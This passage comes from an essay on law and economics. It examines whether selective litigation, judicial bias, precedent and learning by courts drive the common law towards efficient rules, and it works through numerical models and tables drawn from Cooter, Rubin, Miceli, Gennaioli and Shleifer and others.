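| Challenge the bad rule three times as often | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| Challenge both rules equally often | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Challenge the good rule three times as often | 25% | 33% | 57% |

The effects of litigants' selection and judges' accuracy multiply, so either can make up for the other. If litigants challenged good and bad rules equally often, judges who overturned 75% of bad rules and 25% of good ones would make 75% of rules good. Judges deciding at random produce the same share when litigants challenge bad rules three times as often as good ones. If litigants mostly attacked good rules, as in Landes and Posner's model, the more accurate judges would only just get the law back to an even split between good and bad rules.

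The second factor depends on litigants' spending as well as judges' knowledge. In the earlier illustration of Goodman's argument, unequal spending led judges to overturn the bad rule in 62.5% of challenges and the good rule in 37.5%. The ratio of those rates gives a second factor of about 1.7. If the bad rule is also challenged three times as often, the good rule is in force 83% of the time, even though the judges are only following the better-funded brief.

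The first factor can also fail for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. In Miceli's 2008 accident model, the litigation rate is the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that an accident leads to a trial. Strict liability lowers the first chance by making injurers more careful, but raises the second by making a trial more valuable to victims. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% under strict liability and 20% under no liability, and 60% of accidents lead to trial under strict liability but only 20% under no liability. The litigation rates are then 6% and 4%, and judges who decide by coin flip will leave strict liability in force only 40% of the time. That is a bad result if strict liability has the lower total cost. It may well have, since trials are rarer under no liability partly because victims expect so little from suing.

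### When the bad rule disappears

The good rule's share can reach 100% only if litigants never challenge good rules (*a*<sub>G</sub> = 0) or judges never overturn them (*q*<sub>G</sub> = 0). Litigants must also challenge bad rules at least occasionally, and some of those challenges must succeed.

Rubin's collision example meets the first condition. With repeat players on both sides, *a*<sub>G</sub> is zero, so a coin-flipping judge is good enough. If only the delivery firm is a repeat player, *a*<sub>B</sub> is zero and the bad rule completely replaces the good one.

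The good rule can be in force most of the time even if it is sometimes litigated. Suppose an overoptimistic delivery firm occasionally takes it to trial, so that *a*<sub>G</sub> is 1% while *a*<sub>B</sub> is still 30%. The good rule is then in force 97% of the time, odds of 30 to 1. Someone who believes that Rubin's mechanism is roughly right can therefore accept Cooter and Kornhauser's result without much worry. The result is a bigger problem for Priest's argument, because *a*<sub>G</sub> may be close to *a*<sub>B</sub> when trials are cheap.

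The second condition is demanding only in that judges must never overturn a good rule. Judges who meet it will eventually get rid of the bad rule, even if they uphold it in 99 challenges out of 100. But at that rate, if litigants challenge the bad rule in 30% of jurisdictions each year, it will last 333 years on average, and about three quarters of the jurisdictions that started with it will still have it after a century.

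Judges who overturn 99% of bad rules and 1% of good ones never eliminate the bad rule, because one of them occasionally brings it back. But with the original litigation rates, they reduce it to about 0.3% of jurisdictions within a few decades, and most people would rather live under their law than under the coin-flippers'. The survival of some bad rules is therefore not in itself a serious criticism of a legal system. Any judges who sometimes overturn good rules will leave a mixture of good and bad ones, provided that litigants sometimes challenge the good ones. What matters is how large the bad share is, and with coin-flippers and threefold selection it is a quarter of jurisdictions.

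(Judges who all favour the same rule can also drive out the other one, whichever is better.)

### More than two rules

If there were only two rules, a judge who overturned the bad one would have to adopt the good one. Real courts have more options. A court that abandons strict liability, for example, could adopt no liability or negligence, and it could define negligence in many ways.

Suppose 700 jurisdictions each have one of three rules. Each year, litigants challenge the first rule in 10% of the jurisdictions that have it, the second in 20% and the third in 40%. Judges replace every challenged rule with a random draw from the three, upholding it if the same rule is drawn. The numbers settle at 400, 200 and 100 jurisdictions. Each rule then faces 40 challenges a year, and the 120 random draws return 40 jurisdictions to each. Every rule enters the law equally often, but a rule that litigants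 challenge half as often as another lasts twice as long, so it ends up twice as common. In general, a rule's long-run share is proportional to 1/*a*, where *a* is its litigation rate.

If good rules are rare, the law may still be bad most of the time even when litigants challenge bad rules more often. Suppose there is one good rule and 99 bad ones, and litigants challenge each bad rule three times as often as the good one. The good rule then lasts three times as long on average as each bad rule, so it is in force 3/102 of the time, or about 3%. That is triple the 1% it would be without selective litigation, but the law is still bad 97% of the time. For the good rule to be in force half the time, litigants would have to challenge each bad rule 99 times as often as the good one.

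Judges who can recognise a bad rule but don't know what to replace it with help only a little. If they overturn a bad rule 80% of the time and the good rule 20% of the time, and choose replacements at random, the good rule's share rises only to about 11%. Judges who can't tell which rules are bad but are good at choosing replacements help far more. If they decide whether to overturn a rule by flipping a coin, but pick the good rule as the replacement half the time, its share is 75%, the same as in the two-rule case. This difference doesn't appear in the two-rule model because the good rule is the only possible replacement for the bad one.

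One good rule among 99 equally bad ones is an extreme case that exaggerates the weakness of random replacement. Suppose instead that 100 rules cost society $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $100 million a year, and that litigants challenge each rule in proportion to its cost. The best rule would be in force only 19% of the time, but the average cost would be about $19 million a year, compared with $50.5 million if litigants challenged all the rules equally often. Litigation would have removed most of the waste even though judges chose replacements at random. This result depends on lawsuits closely tracking costs, however, and households that each lose a little to a polluting factory may not challenge even a very wasteful rule.

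### Rulings that affect other rules

Perfectly selective litigation would do better still. Yee (2018), in *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences*, describes a model in which litigants always challenge the least efficient precedent in the law and judges rule at random. Yee considers the randomness less far-fetched than lawyers might think, because judges differ in philosophy and make mistakes, and because US Supreme Court decisions in at least one area of securities regulation have been demonstrably random.

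In a toy version, each precedent's efficiency is high, medium or low, and a ruling changes it to one of the three at random. Litigants challenge the low precedents until none are left, then the medium ones, and eventually every precedent is high. They then have to challenge a high one, and two times out of three the judge makes it worse. When that happens, litigants keep challenging the same precedent until a judge restores it, which takes three more rulings on average. So once every precedent has reached high, at most one is below that level at any time, and if there are 1,000 of them, the law is almost perfect.

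This is compatible with Cooter and Kornhauser's result. In the toy version, a precedent that drops below the top grade goes back to court immediately, while each top-grade precedent comes up only about once in 3,000 lawsuits. Good rules are therefore litigated at a rate close to zero compared with bad ones, which nearly meets the first condition for bad rules to disappear.

Yee thinks the toy version is unrealistic because precedents depend on each other. For example, a change in traffic law may affect how well the standard of reasonable care works in accident cases. In the full model, the precedents form a circle, and each has an efficiency between 0 and 1. A ruling on one precedent gives new random efficiencies to it and its two neighbours, so a good precedent can get worse because somebody sued over the one next to it. Since each ruling changes three precedents and litigants can challenge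 only one at a time, fixing one precedent is likely to make another worse.

Yee calls the result "smeared" efficiency. Not all precedents reach maximum efficiency, and a typical one goes through long quiet periods broken by short bursts of litigation, during which its efficiency jumps up and down. Although litigants in this model are highly selective, they can't make the law fully efficient when judges rule at random.

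### Where the law starts and how fast it moves

The 400 jurisdictions in the first example all began with the bad rule, so litigation was almost certain to improve their law. Suppose that 360 of them begin with the good rule. In the first year litigants challenge it in 36, and judges overturn it in 18. Litigants also challenge the bad rule in 12 of the other 40 jurisdictions, and judges replace it in six. The number with the good rule falls to 348 and keeps falling towards 300. Coin-flipping judges therefore improve the law only where it is worse than the long-run mixture of 300 good rules and 100 bad ones. Where earlier judges chose most of the rules well, lawsuits before coin-flippers will undo some of their work, even though litigants are three times as likely to challenge a bad rule as a good one.

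Reaching the long-run share may also take a long time. With the litigation rates in the example, the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by 20% each year, the sum of the two switching chances (5% and 15%). If litigants challenged both rules a tenth as often, the long-run share would still be 75%, but the gap would shrink by only 2% a year. At that rate, jurisdictions that all started with the bad rule would need more than 50 years to reach an even split.

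In that time the good rule may stop being good. A rule that suited horse-drawn carts may be a poor one for cars. Yee mentions this kind of social and technological change but leaves it out of the model. It is easy to add to the two-rule case. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the better rule becomes the worse one. With the original litigation rates, the good rule's share drops from 75% to about 71%. With rates a tenth as high, it drops to about 58%, because courts now correct the law more slowly than circumstances upset it. More litigation then helps even if it is no more selective. The law also never converges completely, because even judges who never overturn a good rule will find that some of the rules they upheld have become bad.

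In the two-rule chain, the starting point eventually stops mattering. The legal scholar Mark Roe argued in 1996 that it may keep mattering in real law. He used chaos theory to suggest that early conditions and historical accidents can have lasting effects, leaving laws well but not perfectly adapted. Rubin found these ideas interesting but noted that Roe admitted they did not yet give refutable predictions.

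### The verdict on litigation alone

Cooter and Kornhauser's result rules out the optimists' strongest claim, that litigation eventually replaces every bad rule whatever the judges do. It allows a weaker claim, that the good rule prevails more often than it would by chance. In the two-rule model, this happens if litigants challenge bad rules more often than good ones and judges overturn good rules no more readily than bad ones. The first factor in the odds is then above 1 and the second is at least 1, so the good rule is in force more than half the time.

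The original aim was to explain Posner's much stronger observation that the common law is efficient almost everywhere. If that means the good rule prevails 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, litigants would have to challenge bad rules 19 times as often as good ones when judges decide by coin flip. If judges instead overturned 80% of the bad rules challenged and 20% of the good ones, a bit less than five times as often would be enough. It is hard to see where a nineteenfold difference would come from, except in the special cases where good rules almost never go to court.

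Given their objections to Rubin's argument, Cooter and Rubinfeld did not expect selective litigation to be a strong force. They similarly concluded that if the common law is efficient, judges' ideas must have made it so. Rubin reports an earlier model by Cooter and colleagues, from 1979, in which the law moved towards efficiency only if judges tried to move it there.

Rubin, who developed the first of the evolutionary models, took longer to give up on them. By 1982 he accepted that the law's progress towards efficiency would be incomplete, and he observed that some people who thought the law was efficient everywhere had rejected the models for that reason. Rubin considered the incompleteness an advantage because the models predicted efficient law only where the litigants represented everybody with a stake in future disputes, and he believed actual law fitted this pattern.

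Rubin was blunter in his 1998 survey, writing that the evolutionary models "have not succeeded in the original task" of explaining why the common law is efficient. He added that this might be because the law was less efficient than Posner had argued.

The failure mattered because economists usually argue for efficiency by describing a process, such as competition, and showing that it leads to efficient results. They don't check whether each firm is charging the right price. Economists who studied law, however, had been judging doctrines one at a time, which made many of their colleagues uncomfortable. A proof that litigation eliminates bad rules would have given them a process to point to. Rubin found no definitive demonstration of any such process in the literature, whether it relied on litigants or on judges.

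He still thought the models had been worth building because they had helped to show when the law is likely to be efficient and when it is not, and had drawn attention to litigants. Other accounts of legal change had either left the mechanism vague or assumed that judges' preferences alone drove it. Depoorter and Rubin took much the same position almost twenty years later. They accepted that a common-law system might tend towards efficiency but considered the outcome "by no means guaranteed".

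Kornhauser's later paper with Cameron, *Learning the Law Together* (2023), models a judge who learns a little about the best rule from each case. In this model, the path of the law depends on which cases arrive, but the law converges on the best rule, and litigants' behaviour strongly affects how quickly it does so. A judge who decides at random learns nothing from cases, so hearing the same dispute repeatedly would not make a correct decision more likely.

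## When judges' biases cancel and when they set the law

Real judges usually have opinions about the rules they apply, rather than deciding at random. Suppose every judge prefers one of two rules and adopts it whenever a case allows. If the judges disagree, some will undo what others have done, and litigants can still move the law towards the good rule. If the judges all prefer the same rule, it will prevail whether it is good or bad.

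### How many biased judges it takes

Miceli worked out this balance in the 2008 accident model, where some judges sympathise with victims and prefer strict liability, while others sympathise with injurers and prefer no liability. Let δ be the fraction of judges who favour whichever rule is bad. A challenge to the bad rule succeeds if it comes before one of the other judges, so *q*<sub>B</sub> is 1 − δ. A challenge to the good rule succeeds if the judge favours the bad one, so *q*<sub>G</sub> is δ. With these values, the long-run odds of the good rule are

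*g* / (1 − *g*) = (*a*<sub>B</sub> / *a*<sub>G</sub>) × (1 − δ) / δ

The bad rule predominates when the odds are below 1. That happens when *a*<sub>G</sub>δ is greater than *a*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ > *a*<sub>B</sub> / (*a*<sub>B</sub> + *a*<sub>G</sub>)

If litigants challenge the bad rule in 30% of jurisdictions each year and the good rule in 10%, the threshold is 75%. Suppose there are 400 jurisdictions, half with each rule, and exactly three quarters of the judges favour the bad rule. Litigants challenge the bad rule in 60 jurisdictions, and a quarter of the judges overturn it, so 15 jurisdictions switch to the good rule. Litigants challenge the good rule in only 20, but three quarters of the judges overturn it, so 15 switch the other way and the split stays even.

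| Judges who favour the bad rule | Long-run share of the good rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% |

An evenly divided bench produces the same 75% as a bench of coin-flippers. A litigant who draws a judge at random from the divided bench has a 50% chance of overturning either rule, so the law turns out the same whether every judge is undecided or half of them favor each side. Canceling the judges' biases leaves their rulings random, so all of the improvement comes from the litigants.

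How much judicial bias litigants can overcome depends on how often they challenge each rule. If they challenge both rules equally often, the threshold is 50% and a bare majority of judges decides which rule predominates. In Rubin's collision example, nobody challenges the good rule, so the threshold is 100%, and the good rule will eventually prevail even if only one judge in a hundred is willing to overturn the bad one. In the earlier accident example, litigants challenged strict liability at a rate of 6% and no liability at 4%, so the threshold is only 40% if strict liability is the good rule. Miceli (2007), in *Legal Change*, concluded that bias can stop the law from moving towards efficiency if a large enough fraction of judges oppose the efficient rule. That fraction can be a minority of judges or nearly all of them, depending on the litigants.

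### What precedent changes

These judges impose their favourite rule at every opportunity. Suppose instead that they follow precedent with probability β, even when they dislike it. This multiplies their chances of overturning the good rule and the bad rule by the same factor, 1 − β. The long-run odds depend only on the ratio of those chances, so the long-run share stays the same. Miceli proved this in 2010 for any pair of overturning probabilities, as long as precedent does not bind judges completely.

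Precedent does slow the law's adjustment. When the bench is evenly divided and doesn't defer to precedent, judges overturn 15% of bad rules and 5% of good ones each year, just as they would by flipping coins. Half of any disturbance to the law then disappears in about three years. If judges follow precedent 90% of the time, they overturn only 1.5% of bad rules and 0.5% of good ones each year, and half of a disturbance takes about 34 years to disappear.

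That delay can be useful. In *Legal Change*, Miceli (2009) argued that binding precedent is desirable because it can restrain biased judges. Suppose 360 of the 400 jurisdictions have the good rule when a new generation of judges arrives who all favour the bad one. Without deference, only 44 of the 360 would still have the good rule after 20 years, but with 90% deference about 294 would. The same deference would obstruct a generation of good judges. If 360 jurisdictions had the bad rule and all the new judges wanted to replace it, about 196 would still have it after 20 years, instead of practically none.

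The claim that precedent affects only the speed of legal change also requires litigation rates to stay the same when judges defer more to precedent. The 2010 model takes these rates as given. In the 2008 accident model, the rates depend on the victim's chance of winning, which depends on precedent. If an evenly divided bench ignores precedent, a victim wins half the time under either rule. If it follows precedent 90% of the time, the victim wins 95% of the time under strict liability and 5% of the time under no liability. Few victims will go to trial with a 5% chance of winning, so the no-liability rule may be challenged less often and last longer. Stronger precedent can therefore change each rule's long-run share.

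### Why a shared bias can be worse than noise

A bias may happen to favour the good rule on any one question, so a fair comparison of bias with noise needs many questions. Suppose judges across the country lean towards defendants, and the pro-defendant rule is the good one on half of all questions. The judges overturn the rule they dislike in 80% of challenges and the rule they like in 20%. As before, litigants challenge bad rules three times as often as good ones.

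Where the judges happen to lean towards the good rule, they decide like the earlier 80% and 20% judges, and the good rule prevails 92% of the time. Where they lean towards the bad rule, the odds of the good rule are 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 to 1, and it prevails 43% of the time. The average is 68%, compared with 75% with judges who flip coins.

| Judges' shared lean | Good rule's share where they favour it | Good rule's share where they favour the bad rule | Average |
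|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin-flippers) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 to 1 | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| 4 to 1 | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| 9 to 1 | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Total | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the biased judges and the coin-flippers each ruled on equal numbers of good and bad rules across many questions, both groups would be right half the time. But the biased judges do more damage because selective litigation has already brought the good rule to 75%. A helpful bias can add at most 25 percentage points to that, while a harmful one can take away 75.

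A shared bias weakens the litigants' influence, whether that influence improves the law or worsens it. If litigants attacked good rules three times as often as bad ones, judges who flipped coins would leave the good rule in force 25% of the time, and judges who shared a 4 to 1 lean would do so 32% of the time on average. When litigants mostly attack bad rules instead, the harm from bias depends on judges sharing it. If half of them leaned 4 to 1 towards defendants and half 4 to 1 towards plaintiffs, the good rule would be in force 75% of the time again on every question.

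Miceli sees a shared bias among judges in the history of American accident law. Before the nineteenth century, strict liability governed most accidents between strangers. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges then replaced it with negligence to help growing businesses, especially railways, which no longer had to pay for accidents that happened despite reasonable care. That motive is long gone, but negligence still governs most accidents. Miceli argues that this is because negligence is also the cheaper rule. Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have little reason to be careful, while negligence gives both sides a reason. People will therefore probably challenge negligence less often, so it should survive even though judges no longer especially favor it.

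This story is plausible, but Miceli infers the lower litigation rate from the rule's efficiency and doesn't count cases. Deference to precedent could explain the same history. Once judges had established negligence almost everywhere, it would have lasted for generations if their successors rarely overturned precedents. It would also be hard for selection alone to keep one rule so dominant if judges were evenly divided, as it would be if they decided cases by flipping coins.

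### Judges who move a rule a little at a time

When a rule can take intermediate values, judges with opposite biases can produce a sound rule rather than just inconsistent decisions. For example, courts may have to decide the speed above which a driver passing a school counts as careless. If one judge sets it too high and another too low, the law may end up near the right speed, even if neither judge would have chosen it.

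In *Adherence to Precedent*, a lecture he gave in 1921 as a New York appeal judge, Benjamin Cardozo observed that some judges look to history and others to social utility, and that some fear change while others are impatient for it. "The eccentricities of judges balance one another", he said, and the result is more uniform than their separate contributions and has a higher average value. He also expected later courts to test each ruling repeatedly until they had discarded the errors. He was talking about a minority of cases, since he thought that in most appeals before his court a judge could reasonably reach only one decision.

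Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez gave this idea a mathematical form in *Case Law versus Statute Law* (2008). Their judges have different preferences, but precedent partly binds them, so each one moves the law only some of the way towards the rule he or she would like:

new rule = (1 − *w*) × old rule + *w* × judge's preferred rule

The weight *w* is small when precedent is strong. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, derive the same equation by assuming that a larger change requires more effort from a judge and draws more criticism.

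Suppose half of all judges think 20 mph is the right limit for the school rule and half think 40 mph. In each of many jurisdictions, the first judge sets the limit he or she prefers, and every later judge moves the existing limit a tenth of the way towards his or her own preference. For example, a judge who wants 20 mph and inherits 40 mph will set 38 mph. The table tracks the average limit across jurisdictions and the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from that average.

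| Later rulings in each jurisdiction | Average speed (mph) | Spread (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 2.6 |
| Long run | 30 | 2.3 |

The distribution of rules across jurisdictions stabilizes, but each new judge still moves the rule in their own jurisdiction up or down a little. The spread would shrink to zero if each ruling counted for less than the one before, as in a running average. The hundredth ruling would then have a weight of 1%, and the spread at that point would be 1 mph. But a court whose rulings had so little weight could hardly adjust the rule if cars or roads changed.

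Ponzetto and Fernandez concluded that case law becomes more efficient and predictable over time, even without selective litigation. A ruling on a 40 mph rule lowers it on average, and a ruling on a 20 mph rule raises it, so the extremes disappear even if people litigate every rule equally often. Selective litigation moves the law away from extreme rules faster if those rules cause more waste and people take them to court sooner.

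The average limit, however, stays at the judges' average view. If the best limit is 30 mph, the law becomes very good, although no judge wanted 30 mph. If the best limit is 20 mph, the law settles about 10 mph too high, and the half of jurisdictions that started with the right rule lose it. Litigants can do little about this. Even if they challenged limits above 30 mph three times as often as limits below it, the law would average about 29 mph, because judges so rarely let it get near 20 mph.

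Averaging can still help when the centre is wrong. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, the loss from a mistaken rule rises with the square of its distance from the best one. The average loss is then proportional to the square of the spread plus the square of the distance between the centre and the best rule. If 30 mph is best, that sum falls from 100 to about 5 as the spread shrinks. If 20 mph is best, it falls only from 200 to about 105, because the 100 that comes from the wrong centre remains as long as the judges' average view stays the same.

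### Judges who replace a rule outright

Gennaioli and Shleifer use this equation to reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Ponzetto and Fernandez. They find that the law converges to the best possible rule only if every judge is unbiased. Gradual revision reduces the swings in the law but doesn't end them, and they grow as judges disagree more.

Most of their paper is about overruling, in which a judge replaces a precedent completely. In their example, an unleashed dog has bitten someone. The rule is a point on a scale of aggressiveness from 0, a placid golden retriever, to 1, a pit bull, and owners of dogs above that point must pay. If unnecessary leashes and preventable bites are equally bad mistakes, the best point is 0.5. Some judges are unbiased and choose it. Half of the others sympathise with victims and choose a lower point, and the other half sympathise with owners and choose a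 higher one.

A judge who overrules has to write more, persuade colleagues and risk criticism, so judges tolerate a rule that is close enough to their preferred rule. Suppose they overrule only when the existing rule is at least 0.2 away from the one they want.

| Points preferred by pro-victim, unbiased and pro-owner judges | What happens to the law |
|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | The first judge's rule lasts forever |
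| 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 | The two biased rules keep replacing each other, unless an unbiased judge made the first rule, which then lasts |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | All three rules keep replacing each other |

Overruling does not improve the law on average in any of these cases. Biased judges are as willing to replace unbiased rules as unbiased judges are to replace biased ones. Society would do just as well, on average, if the first judge's rule were permanent, and people would know what the law was.

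The result changes if unbiased judges are more willing to overrule than biased ones. In the middle row of the table, suppose unbiased judges replace any rule more than 0.1 away from their own, while biased judges still tolerate a distance of up to 0.2. Unbiased judges then replace both biased rules, and nobody replaces the unbiased rule, so even a few unbiased judges will eventually bring the whole law to 0.5. This doesn't happen in the bottom row, where the biased judges dislike the unbiased rule enough to overrule it. Gennaioli and Shleifer also think that in some areas of law the most biased judges are likely to be the most active.

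Biased judges may moderate their rulings if they expect others to overrule them. A judge who prefers a rule at 0 might choose 0.3 because unbiased judges would not overrule it. But this moves the law towards the best rule, 0.5, only if enough of the other judges are unbiased. If too few are, anticipating their rulings can lead even an unbiased judge to move away from the best rule.

Litigants may not help improve the law as much as Rubin and Priest hoped. They often know which way an appeal court leans, and Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that the losing side will appeal when it expects a sympathetic court, whatever the merits of the rule. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and an appeal would cost each side $8,000. If the court is open to changing the rule, the case goes ahead when the two sides' estimates of the chance of success differ by more than 16 percentage points, whether the rule is good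 or bad. In the two-rule model, equal litigation rates would cut the good rule's share under an evenly divided bench from 75% to 50%, and would lower Miceli's threshold by the same amount, from 75% to 50%.

Rubin's argument depends on litigants having a stake in future cases, and frequent overruling also reduces that stake. The bus company expected a new collision rule to save it $100,000 in future cases, but it would save much less if another court were likely to reverse the rule the following year. Gennaioli and Shleifer accept that litigants who look far enough ahead will still fight bad rules harder than good ones. They think this would reduce the swings in the law but not end them, because someone would always be ready to challenge a good rule before a court biased against it.

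### Distinguishing and compromise

A court can also change the law by distinguishing a case, which means keeping the old precedent for some circumstances and making a new rule for the rest. For example, a court might keep the rule on aggressive dogs for quiet streets and make owners liable for any loose dog in a crowded playground. Gennaioli and Shleifer found in a companion paper that distinguishing improves the law on average even when judges are biased, although it doesn't guarantee an efficient result. Some disagreement among judges is useful here because it gives them a reason to revise the law, and each revision brings in a fact that the earlier rule ignored.

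This is a more promising role for biased judges, but it wouldn't work with ignorant ones. The judges in these models dislike both unnecessary leashes and preventable bites, and their bias only affects how they weigh one against the other. They know that more dangerous situations call for more care. A judge who distinguished cases by the dog's colour would add detail to the law without improving it, as would one who excused owners in playgrounds and held them liable on empty streets.

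Divided judges can also stop undoing each other's work by compromising. In *Evolution of the Common Law and the Emergence of Compromise*, Whitman (2000) models judges as self-interested, caring about their private aims and their reputations. He derives when they settle on a single rule and when the law oscillates, and examines when a compromise can end the oscillation.

In the dog-bite example, suppose half of the judges want 0.35, the other half want 0.65, and they keep overruling each other. If one of them adopts 0.5 as a compromise, it is only 0.15 away from what either group wants, so no judge thinks it worth overruling, and dog owners have a rule they can rely on. But the compromise would be just as stable if 0.65 were the best point, and the law would then never return to 0.65, even though half of the judges had been right about it.

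### Where a correct average comes from

The 20 mph and 40 mph judges look incompetent individually, since each is 10 mph away from the best limit of 30 mph, but they are informative as a group. When the limit is 40 mph, half of them lower it and the rest leave it alone, and when it is 20 mph, half of them raise it. Bad limits therefore tend to improve, while a limit of 30 mph moves by only 1 mph at a time.

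They can do this only because their opinions are centred on the right speed, which requires some knowledge of how fast cars stop and how children behave near roads. Judges who knew nothing about either would also have an average opinion, and the law would settle around it just as smoothly. Convergence among rulings is therefore no evidence that the resulting rule is good.

Cardozo himself described how the average of many judges' views could be wrong. He warned that a judge may believe he is following the mood of his time when he is only following people who share his background, schooling and profession. He thought legal training could widen that group but never free a judge from it entirely. If most judges drive to work and few walk, they may all set the speed limit outside a school too high, and neither a long series of rulings nor a majority vote among them would lower it.

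## What judges must know, and where they could learn it

Judges who lean towards defendants can look knowledgeable on any question where the pro-defendant rule happens to be the good one. They may have the same *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub> on that question as judges who know which rule is better, so rulings on a single question don't show whether judges know the better rule or just lean towards defendants.

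### Telling knowledge from taste

The difference shows up across many questions, provided that the side favored by the good rule varies. Suppose the good rule is pro-defendant on half of all questions and pro-plaintiff on the other half. The average of *q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>G</sub> across all questions then measures how much information a judge's rulings carry about the merits of the rules.

A judge who always adopts the pro-defendant rule has a gap of 1 where that rule is good and −1 where it is bad. Her average is zero, the same as a coin-flipper's. A judge who is always right averages 1, and the noisy judge with the 60% and 40% rates averages 0.2. If good and bad rules come before a judge equally often, the share of rulings that she gets right is

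½ *q*<sub>B</sub> + ½ (1 − *q*<sub>G</sub>) = ½ + ½ (*q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>G</sub>)

so an average gap of 0.2 means that she is right 60% of the time.

If the pro-defendant rule were the good one on 80% of questions, a judge who always adopted it would have an average gap of 0.6 without reading any briefs. Averaging separately over the questions where the defendant's side is right and those where the plaintiff's side is right, then taking the midpoint of the two averages, corrects for this. Other shortcuts, such as always preferring the older rule, need the same correction.

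This definition concerns rulings, and the knowledge behind them can come from someone other than the judge. In the illustration of Goodman's argument, judges who followed the better-funded brief had a gap of 0.25, but the gap could be negative if a rich factory faced a hundred poor households. Such judges are informative only if the better-funded side usually has the better case.

A positive average doesn't guarantee good law, either. Consider a judge who adopts the pro-defendant rule 95% of the time when it is good and 75% of the time when it is bad. Her gaps are 0.9 and −0.5, which average 0.2, so she is as informative as the noisy judge. Suppose litigants challenge bad rules three times as often as good ones. In the two-rule chain, judges like her would leave the good rule in force 98% of the time on questions where their lean was correct and 50% of the time on the others. Although their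 rulings respond to the merits, their lean toward defendants brings the average down to 74%, slightly below the 75% that coin-flippers achieve and well below the noisy judges' 82%.

### Learning the standard of care from accidents

Some critics have doubted that judges could ever know enough to improve the law. Rubin reports that Peter Aranson thought judges who sought efficiency would face the same impossible calculations as the central planners of an economy. Cooter, Kornhauser and Lane had already responded to a similar worry about accident law in *Liability Rules, Limited Information, and the Role of Precedent* (1979). Earlier studies had concluded that judges lacked the information to discover the efficient level of care, but Cooter and colleagues argued that judges don't have to discover it all at once, because they can revise the legal standard of care from case to case.

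The standard of care is the amount of precaution that a negligence rule demands. The usual framework comes from John Brown's 1973 model, which *A Tale of Two Models (or is it Methods)*, a draft essay by Kornhauser (2018), sets out. In the model, society's total cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm from accidents, and each extra unit of care prevents less harm than the one before. The table applies the model to a hypothetical swimming pool where lifeguards cost $15,000 each. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a season.

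| Lifeguards | Cost of lifeguards | Expected harm | Total cost | Harm prevented by the last lifeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 | 66 | 24 |
| 3 | 45 | 22 | 67 | 14 |
| 4 | 60 | 13 | 73 | 9 |
| 5 | 75 | 8 | 83 | 5 |

A judge who had this table would set the standard at two lifeguards. Real judges don't have it, but they can learn one line of it from a lawsuit. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel 2007) cites Bruce Chapman's account, in which the plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant left out a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that requiring the precaution was reasonable, for example because it was worth its cost.

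Suppose the standard is one lifeguard, and a swimmer is hurt at a pool that has one. Her lawyer argues that a second lifeguard would have cost $15,000 and prevented $24,000 of expected harm. The court only has to compare those two numbers to see that it should raise the standard to two. Someone hurt at a pool with two lifeguards can't make the same argument, because a third would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm. If the standard were five, an operator sued for having only four could show that hiring a fifth would have cost three times as much as the harm it would have prevented, and the court could lower the standard.

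Cooter and colleagues describe the sequence of decisions with differential equations. If the standard *s* can take any value, a simple equation that behaves in this way is

d*s*/d*t* = *k* (−*p*′(*s*) *A* − *w*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the chance of an accident, *A* is the harm it does, *w* is the price of a unit of care and *k* is the speed at which courts revise the standard. The term −*p*′(*s*) *A* is the harm that a little more care would prevent. The standard rises when this exceeds the cost of that care and falls when it is less. Because each extra unit of care prevents less harm than the last, the two are equal at only one level of care, the efficient one. The 1979 paper likewise concluded that the only stable resting point of its own equations is efficient.

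The result assumes that the care litigants took determines what the court can learn, but that the court doesn't simply adopt their level of care as the standard. If it did, and most pools had one lifeguard, it would conclude that one was enough. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, gives a reason not to rely on custom in this way. A whole industry may neglect a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough to pay for investigating it. Hemel therefore values findings of fault partly because they inform everyone else about how to avoid accidents.

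Precedent matters because it lets one court use what another has learned. Brown found that liability rules applied by courts with limited information didn't lead people to take the right amount of care. According to Kornhauser, the 1979 paper showed that such rules do work in the long run if courts keep adjusting the standards. It also seems to matter that courts turn what they learn into a standard. Jain, in *Negligence as Failure to Take Some Cost-Justified Precaution*, shows that no liability rule is efficient if courts instead call someone negligent for omitting any precaution worth its cost.

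This is much less demanding for judges than central planning would be, but they still have to do better than chance at judging whether a lifeguard's benefit exceeds the cost. They also have to care about the answer, as Rubin observed of this model.

### When finding out costs too much

A court doesn't have time to examine every case this closely. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti 2010) models a court that must choose which cases to investigate. Activities lie on a scale from harmless to dangerous, and beyond some point they do more harm than good. The court wants to permit everything below that point and forbid everything above it, but it doesn't know where the point is. Its earlier investigations have shown that activities up to a certain level are acceptable and that activities above some higher level are not. When a case falls in between, the court can investigate,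 which takes resources and reveals the right answer, or apply the nearest precedent, which takes none but may be wrong.

In one of their examples, a court has held a landowner liable to preschool children who trespassed and were hurt in a sand pit. If the next victim is six years old, the court can safely follow that ruling. If the next victims are teenagers who had been drinking, following it would save just as much time but be riskier, because the best rule might hold teenagers responsible for themselves.

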